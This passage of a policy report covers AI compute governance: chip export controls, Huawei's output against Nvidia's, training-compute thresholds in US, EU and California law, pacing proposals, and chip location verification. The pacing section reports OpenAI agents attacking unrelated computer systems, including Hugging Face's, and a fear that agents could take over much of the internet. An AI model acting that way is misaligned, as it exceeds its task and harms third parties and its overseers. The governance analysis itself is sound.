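McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each. Official and industry estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 Huawei AI chips. To be generous to Huawei, McGuire also calculated a case with twice the highest of these figures and rapid growth afterwards:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
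| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the generous case, Huawei makes 18 per cent as many chips as Nvidia in 2025 and 40 per cent as many in 2027. Its share of computing power still falls, because the average Huawei chip goes from a little over a quarter as powerful as the average Nvidia chip to about a twentieth as powerful. McGuire's median case assumes half as many Huawei chips, which makes the share under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

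The chips improve slowly because China's leading foundry, SMIC, can't buy the equipment it needs for more advanced processes. It is stuck at 7 nanometres, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Huawei even planned a 2026 chip with less processing power than its best chip of 2025. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most of the dies for the 2025 chip, in which case Huawei's past sales overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

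These estimates rely on both companies' published plans, and Nvidia might deliver late. They also leave out other Chinese chip designers. But small errors wouldn't change the conclusion, because even a hundredfold increase in the number of chips by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026 is similar.

Other writers see faster progress. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) cites an analysis that found Chinese chip-equipment makers far more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago, and says Huawei is building 7-nanometre factories in Shenzhen. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found the restrictions helped Chinese companies fix weak points in their supply chains. Both may be right that China is advancing. More 7-nanometre factories would let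 Huawei make more chips, but with a process that was current in 2020.

### Do the controls make China more self-reliant?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls only speed up China's move toward self-reliance, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American compute. CSIS has published similar arguments. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort to end reliance on foreign chips, which Howell thinks the controls accelerated.

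Controls on chip sales can help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and the extra revenue pays for research. But this argument applies much less to controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if the Chinese government allows it, and Beijing told companies to halt their H200 orders. In EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Harding, a security expert at CSIS, says some policymakers now feel misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, since Chinese companies obtained and copied leading technology.

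### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how American policy would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each has two results for 2030, depending on how well Chinese factories increase production.

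| American policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the second scenario, the lead in 2027 would be about sixfold without strict enforcement and twice that with it. By 2030, Chinese production matters more in that scenario than any other factor.

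The table also allows a test of Huang's argument. If Huang is entirely right, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and a rental policy keeps it weak. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but the lead in 2027 is much larger under strict enforcement. If Chinese production would be the same under both policies, strict enforcement gives the larger lead in 2030 as well. Judged on compute alone, strict enforcement is therefore the better policy. This comparison excludes the revenue from Chinese customers and the fact that an American cloud company can cut off a tenant but can't take back a Chinese-made chip.

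Under strict enforcement, China could reach a fifth of American compute by 2030 only if its factories produced a far larger share of the world's total than the 2 per cent McGuire forecasts. A five-to-one American lead is therefore better read as a pessimistic case for the United States than as one of two equally likely outcomes.

The leads look smaller when converted into time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a 17-fold lead equals about 19 months, a fivefold lead about 11 months, and a threefold lead about seven. Whether a few months matter depends on what AI can do in that time. Rhodium Group describes a dispute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think full automation of that process may be near and could give the leader a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can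 slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Huang treats self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development, which would make a lead of several months much less important.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path is more likely than either scenario, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House to keep the United States from committing to one. China would meanwhile continue to build its own industry. Both scenarios also assume that the U.S. government stops smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has so far failed to do.

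### What the controls cost companies and alliances

Chip companies spend heavily on research and factories before they sell anything, so ITIF warned in 2023 that losing Chinese customers would leave American and allied companies with less to invest. This argument is weaker for AI chips because of the shortage. Nvidia and its suppliers can hardly keep up with orders from other customers, so each lost Chinese sale costs them little. Companies that make chip equipment or ordinary chips don't necessarily have other buyers waiting, and Nvidia could have fewer waiting in the future.

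Howell goes further and opposes any new limits on H200 sales. He argues that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use different processes, packaging and memory, so production can't move from one to the other. But Nvidia's reported shift of TSMC capacity in March 2026 suggests that it can. His more general objection, that governments are bad at directing companies' production, doesn't depend on this point.

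RAND's February 2026 report warns that overly strict controls could hollow out American industry and push partners towards Chinese products. This is compatible with Heim's call for the government to enforce the chip controls faster, because the two publications deal with different markets. The February report finds that the United States no longer has a monopoly in AI and drones, and countries that can't buy American drones can buy Chinese ones. But China is short of AI chips itself, so it can't supply large numbers of them to countries that can't buy Nvidia's. The warning is therefore much more persuasive for drones than for AI chips today. Heim's case could weaken if Chinese factories ever produced a surplus of chips.

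The controls depend on allies, who also bear costs. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that the Dutch and Japanese controls are narrower than the American ones and don't single out China. Companies in these countries have different commercial interests, and their governments don't always share Washington's view of China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's list grew, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained important technologies. AI chips come from fewer companies than most of the goods on CoCom's list did, which should help, but the American rules have already expanded from chips to memory, equipment and rented computing.

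Few supporters of the controls would object to the domestic investment that Wessner recommends alongside targeted restrictions, since a delay of about a year is more valuable to a country that uses the time well. The main disagreement is over how narrow the restrictions should be.

### Using the controls to bargain

Chips are now part of trade negotiations, and Chatham House thinks the United States is bargaining badly. US policy has swung between restricting chip sales and allowing them, which makes it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Chatham House would prefer that allies agree on several layers of control, including compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on who can run advanced models, so that a rival would have to get around all of them.

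Bargaining also conflicts with the other aims. A restriction is useful in a negotiation only if the United States might lift it, and lifting it gives up whatever it did to slow China. China also has leverage through its dominance in rare earths and other critical minerals, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that ThinkTankWeekly summarised before the 2026 Trump–Xi summit. Permission to buy H200s was a weaker offer than it looked in December 2025, since Chinese customs turned the chips away a month later.

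## Training compute as a trigger for regulation

Export controls govern who gets chips. Governments also use training compute in domestic regulation, to decide which developers must test their models and report on them. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which these duties apply. It works a bit like a rule that lorries above a certain weight must stop for inspection. Weight is quick to check and picks out the vehicles that could do the most damage, though it doesn't show whether their brakes work.

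Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best first filter available for general-purpose models. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to have more capabilities. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

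Their case therefore depends mostly on practical advantages. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, so duties can begin before the model exists. The calculation is easy, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Cutting compute to stay below the threshold usually makes the model less capable and therefore less dangerous. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers.

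Heim and Koessler want the threshold to trigger only the first steps: telling the regulator about the model, testing it and assessing its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

### Three rules compared

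| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Notify the government of current and planned training, report on the security of the weights, share the results of safety tests | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its infrastructure | Publish transparency reports; the largest companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
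| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force | In force |

The executive order mainly collected information for the government. The EU's rule goes furthest because it also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. Its threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and the rule presumes that any general-purpose model above it poses a systemic risk.

SB 53 succeeded a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review, the strictest requirements apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. These developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more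 than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law sets no standard for what they must do about those risks. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that fines can reach $1 million per violation and that the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that rules may be wrong if written early and useless if written late, so California first requires companies to disclose what they know. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor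 of California, recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The laws also have to define which operations count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most 14 per cent for the large models they knew of. A model may also be fine-tuned many times, often by different companies, which makes a running total hard to keep. The EU and California still chose broader definitions. A recital in the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever led to success.

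Definitions of training compute that include more than pre-training have held up better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a count of pre-training compute alone would leave out.

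### Capable models below the threshold

Distillation produces models that are much more capable than their own training compute suggests. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training material. A developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on that material and nine trillion tokens of other text:

writing the material: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

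training the small model: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's, even with the synthetic data included. To cover such a model, a law would also have to count the compute used to train the large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about the large model's size, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But if regulators counted that compute, anyone who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could be regulated as a frontier developer.

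Extra computation at inference is even harder to fit into a training threshold. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it write a hundred answers and pick the best. Either method improves the results without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them addressed inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses extra computation at inference.

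That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and the actual saving presumably varies a great deal between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check which answer is right, as in much of mathematics and programming. The laws also partly cover what happens after training. Once a model is above the EU's threshold, its developer must report serious incidents, including those that happen while people are using it. The problem remains for models that never reach the threshold, because this requirement doesn't apply to them.

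Ansari also rates twenty ways to govern inference, which would monitor how people use models, verify which model is running or enforce limits on it. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

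A narrow biological model may need no more than 10^23 FLOP, as AlphaFold 2 showed, which is a hundredth of the EU's threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 256 H100s could perform that much computation in eleven days, which is within reach of a well-equipped university. The executive order had a separate threshold for biological models, but President Trump revoked the order. Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds only for general-purpose models and leave narrow ones partly to other regulation, which is reasonable but requires someone to write that regulation.

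Finally, thresholds become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. This seems to be a reason to lower thresholds over time, but Heim and Koessler point out that there are also reasons to raise them. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, and cheaper computing brings more small companies above any fixed threshold. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on whether the law is meant to track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced developers, which is unclear in current laws.

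The AI researcher Sara Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted, because the relation between compute and risk is unstable. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which can be useful as filters even if they don't measure risk well. Their reply is a good response to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because the developers of those models only have to do some extra testing and paperwork. It is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody is obliged to examine them.

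### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives data on how well Anthropic's models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less", and links to a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

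One of the leading developers advanced the frontier while mostly staying below 10^26 operations, which is the best evidence so far that this threshold is a poor trigger. Many people had assumed that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. In 2025, Kilpatrick Townsend cited an Epoch AI projection of about ten models above it by 2026 and many more afterwards, as developers kept building larger clusters.

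SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and one commenter in the thread thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, took more than 10^26 operations. But duties tied to a particular frontier model don't apply to a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is. A new company that learned to train as efficiently could reach the frontier without being covered by the law.

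The same commenter had earlier guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations. That guess was at least three times too high if those were among the models Kaplan meant. Part of the confusion may come from number formats. SB 53 counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, so a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers can run its H100s twice as long before reaching the threshold as one that trains with 8-bit numbers.

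The original post calls the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a secret project would need fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed. The commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, or about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A cluster that size would be hard to hide.

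California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Where to put the number, and what else could trigger duties

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch many more of these models. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that uses this number. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also argues that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

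Kaplan's statement weakens that comparison, since most of Anthropic's own 2026 models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. But the worry about small companies has some basis. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost around $28 million at $4 an hour. Few startups spend that much on one model today, but more will be able to as chips get cheaper. Efficient leading developers and ambitious startups may soon use similar amounts of compute, in which case no single compute threshold could cover those developers without also covering the startups.

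SB 53 already uses revenue, a measure of company size, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Combining this test with a lower compute threshold would cover Anthropic and exempt most startups. But revenue has little to do with danger, since a laboratory with rich investors and no product or revenue could train a very capable model.

A law could also use spending as its trigger. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model. This test could catch an expensive distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But companies would argue about whether salaries and failed experiments count, and one that owns its chips can report lower costs than one that rents them. Efficiency gains weaken a spending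 test as well as a compute threshold. The foundation's main concern is that different definitions in five or ten states would make compliance needlessly complicated.

Heim and Koessler consider tests of what a model can do a better guide to risk than training compute, but the tests come too late to serve as a first filter, because a developer can't fully test a model it hasn't trained. Good tests are also expensive, and developers have an incentive to choose easy ones. The number of users helps indicate how much damage a fault could do, but nobody knows it before release. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Thresholds based on it would go out of date more slowly, but setting them requires a reliable estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely.

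Anthropic's draft uses a compute threshold to select models, then applies a test of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a selected model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This two-step approach is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The second step is the difficult one because someone has to predict the harm from an unreleased model.

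### Should the frontier move more slowly?

Thresholds normally determine who must report and test. Since September 2026, developers have also discussed limiting how fast they make their models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

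Under Amodei's plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt in training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that even a year or two would be very valuable now.

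Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal, and he doubts that the AI industry should police itself. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for outsiders to check them, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

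In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Because these limits are set in days, applying them doesn't require measuring capability. But they don't restrict how much better each new model may be, and a law would still have to define which models they cover.

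OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It follows directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

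A perplexity limit stays equally strict when a new algorithm reaches the same perplexity with a third of the operations, whereas a compute limit becomes three times looser. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation organisation METR who considers a perplexity limit "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) supports the point with data from 13 OpenAI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Larger training runs may explain some of the change. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the numbers may not apply equally to other skills.

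Perplexity is also a flawed measure. It doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training, so GPT-4o and o3 would score about the same. According to Lorica, Kaplan worries that a cap on pre-training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Kaplan also worries that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then leap ahead when the cap rose.

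Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other pacing proposals. One of their objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* is that developers could cheat. For example, a developer could leave the letter Z out of the training data, and the model would score badly on ordinary text while remaining nearly as useful.

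Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, return to compute but apply the limit to a whole company. Each developer would log all its chip-hours by purpose and disclose what share goes to research on more capable models. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of the company's compute serves customers. The limit covers pre-training, reinforcement learning and small experiments alike, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving work from one to another. Capabilities research is hard to define, however, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra auditing could bring the error down to about 6 per cent. Anthropic has begun to publish a similar breakdown of its own compute in *Measurements for understanding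 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

A limit on the compute used in a single training run looks like the weakest of these options, because so much recent progress has come from greater efficiency. A limit based on measured capability is better, provided that the measurement includes the effects of post-training and is done by someone other than the developer. Compute records are more useful for checking where a company's effort goes.

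### Cloud companies as intermediaries

All these rules depend on regulators knowing who is training large models. Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are an obvious source of this information. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed bank-style "know your customer" checks on companies that develop advanced AI. According to Ansari's summary, a 2024 paper by Heim and others proposed that cloud companies also verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

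California's vetoed bill would have adopted part of this by requiring operators of computing clusters to assess customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, according to LegiPlex. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check whether their customers have owners in China, but for export control, not safety.

A provider knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer rents and for how long. This is enough to calculate the most that the customer could have computed. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, with 16-bit numbers and no idle time:

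10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can therefore rule out a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations without looking at any data. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed doubles and exceeds the threshold, so the provider would have to ask the customer which format it used. The provider also can't easily tell whether the chips were used to train one model, train twenty small ones or run a model that answered questions from the public. Patterns in power use and network traffic offer some clues, and researchers are working on better technical checks.

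A customer can also hide a project's total compute by splitting it among several providers, unless they all report to the same regulator. A company that trains in its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, has no separate provider to report it. Rules for cloud companies would therefore reveal less about such companies than about OpenAI, Anthropic and unfamiliar newcomers, so developers with their own chips would need to be required to report directly.

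The privacy objection is much stronger against monitoring inference than against checking large rentals. Checking a company that rents thousands of chips for months affects few customers and requires little more than a contract and billing records. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software, and a provider may have to read a request to judge whether it is dangerous. Ansari notes that such monitoring directly affects users' privacy and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Monitoring by cloud companies would also miss anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own hardware. Governments can therefore justify requiring reports on very large rentals fairly easily, but they would need much better evidence of danger before asking cloud companies to read users' requests.

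## Tracking chips and building limits into them

Export licences, customer checks and cloud companies' records all depend on people telling the truth about who has which chips. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or attached to it, could provide some of this information directly or limit what the chip's owner can do. Other products already have such mechanisms. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which summarises the earlier CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps.

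Debates about these mechanisms often treat a location check as if it were an off switch. There are really three functions, and each raises different problems:

| Function | Example | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting where a chip is | A server times the chip's replies | Finding smuggled chips | Doesn't show who uses the chip |
| Reporting what a chip does | The chip keeps a signed count of its operations | Checking reports about large training runs | Doesn't stop anything |
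| Stopping a chip from doing something | The chip slows down without a valid licence | Making smuggled chips less useful | Fails if the owner can remove the limit |

### Timing a chip's replies

The most popular method of location verification measures signal delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

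maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A reply to one landmark therefore shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle. Using several landmarks can narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

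For export controls, it is often enough to place a chip within a circle. Hainan, the closest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. (A smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.) Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond. A slow reply proves very little, since network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

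The chip needs a unique key that its owner can't copy, firmware (built-in low-level software) that answers the challenge quickly, and a network connection. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A smuggler could put a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, but the detour would add at least 25 milliseconds to the response time. Copying the key would work much better, because an ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer in the chip's place.

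GPS would give a more exact position than signal delay, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also concludes that signal delay is less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the signal-delay method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

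### What it would cost and what it would miss

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a landmark network of 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the high end, the network's annual cost is only the price of about 460 H200s.

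CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments may be compatible, since the IAPS figures cover firmware and servers but not the officials who would have to register chips and follow up suspicious results. CSET compared the available methods by how well outsiders can verify the result, how accurate the result is, how hard the method is to cheat and how easily an inspector can repeat it. It ranked a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, above other ways of locating chips, as well as inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in.

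CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

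A more serious problem is that a chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network. Smugglers often divert chips in transit, and a buyer in China has no reason to let a smuggled chip respond. The system would then have to treat a missing response as a warning sign, which works only if someone knows which chips should be responding. Chips also stop responding when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, operators would replace about 4,500 of every million exported chips each year, and inspectors would have to distinguish these from smuggled chips.

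CSET wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip company has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers. It recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, and require a particular one only after a period of testing.

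Avellar and Grunewald also discuss ways to cheat the timing. A smuggler could take over a landmark, or use very fast private connections to make a distant chip look near. Fast connections can fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that relies only on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

### Other checks that could start within a year

Signal delay is one of ten checks that Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce in about a year. They sort them by whether they verify a chip's location, its user or its use:

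| What it verifies | Check | Effectiveness | Invasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | No |
| | On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| | Fixed video cameras | Medium | Somewhat, during setup |
| | Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Somewhat |
| | Random requests to return a chip | High | Somewhat |
| | Signal delay | High | No |
| User | Stricter customer checks | Medium | No |
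| | Audits of those customer checks | Medium | No |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | No |
| | Audits of how much compute a cloud company gives each customer | Medium | Somewhat |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements. All three checks they rate highly concern location, so regulators have better tools for finding a chip than for learning who uses it or why. This gap matters more under the remote-access rule of November 2026, which a data centre can break without moving any chips. An audit of cloud capacity could help, because it would show whether a customer has more compute than the rule allows without a licence.

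Even on-site inspections can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group filled a site with non-working copies of servers and put serial-number stickers on them, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment actually runs. Video inspections can also be faked, because AI can now produce a convincing live picture of a data centre. An auditor can make faking the video harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code.

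Random return requests avoid both problems. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, perhaps with replacements on loan. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. A small sample is enough to catch large-scale diversion. If a buyer has resold a share f of its chips and BIS asks for n of them,

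chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a buyer has resold a tenth of its chips, 30 requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one resold chip. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think that would be enough. They favour checks that private companies and accredited auditors can carry out, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

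### Offline licensing and the fixed set

Finding a smuggled chip doesn't stop anyone from using it. When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked for ideas for technical features that could limit the training of large models, and said chips with such features might be exempt. The 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales, Heim and their colleagues describes two such mechanisms.

The first is offline licensing. A chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. One version would work like this:

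1. A regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, issues a digitally signed licence for one particular chip and a certain amount of work.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, which is why the method is called offline.
3. The chip checks the signature and subtracts each operation from the permitted total.
4. When nothing is left, the owner has to get a new licence.

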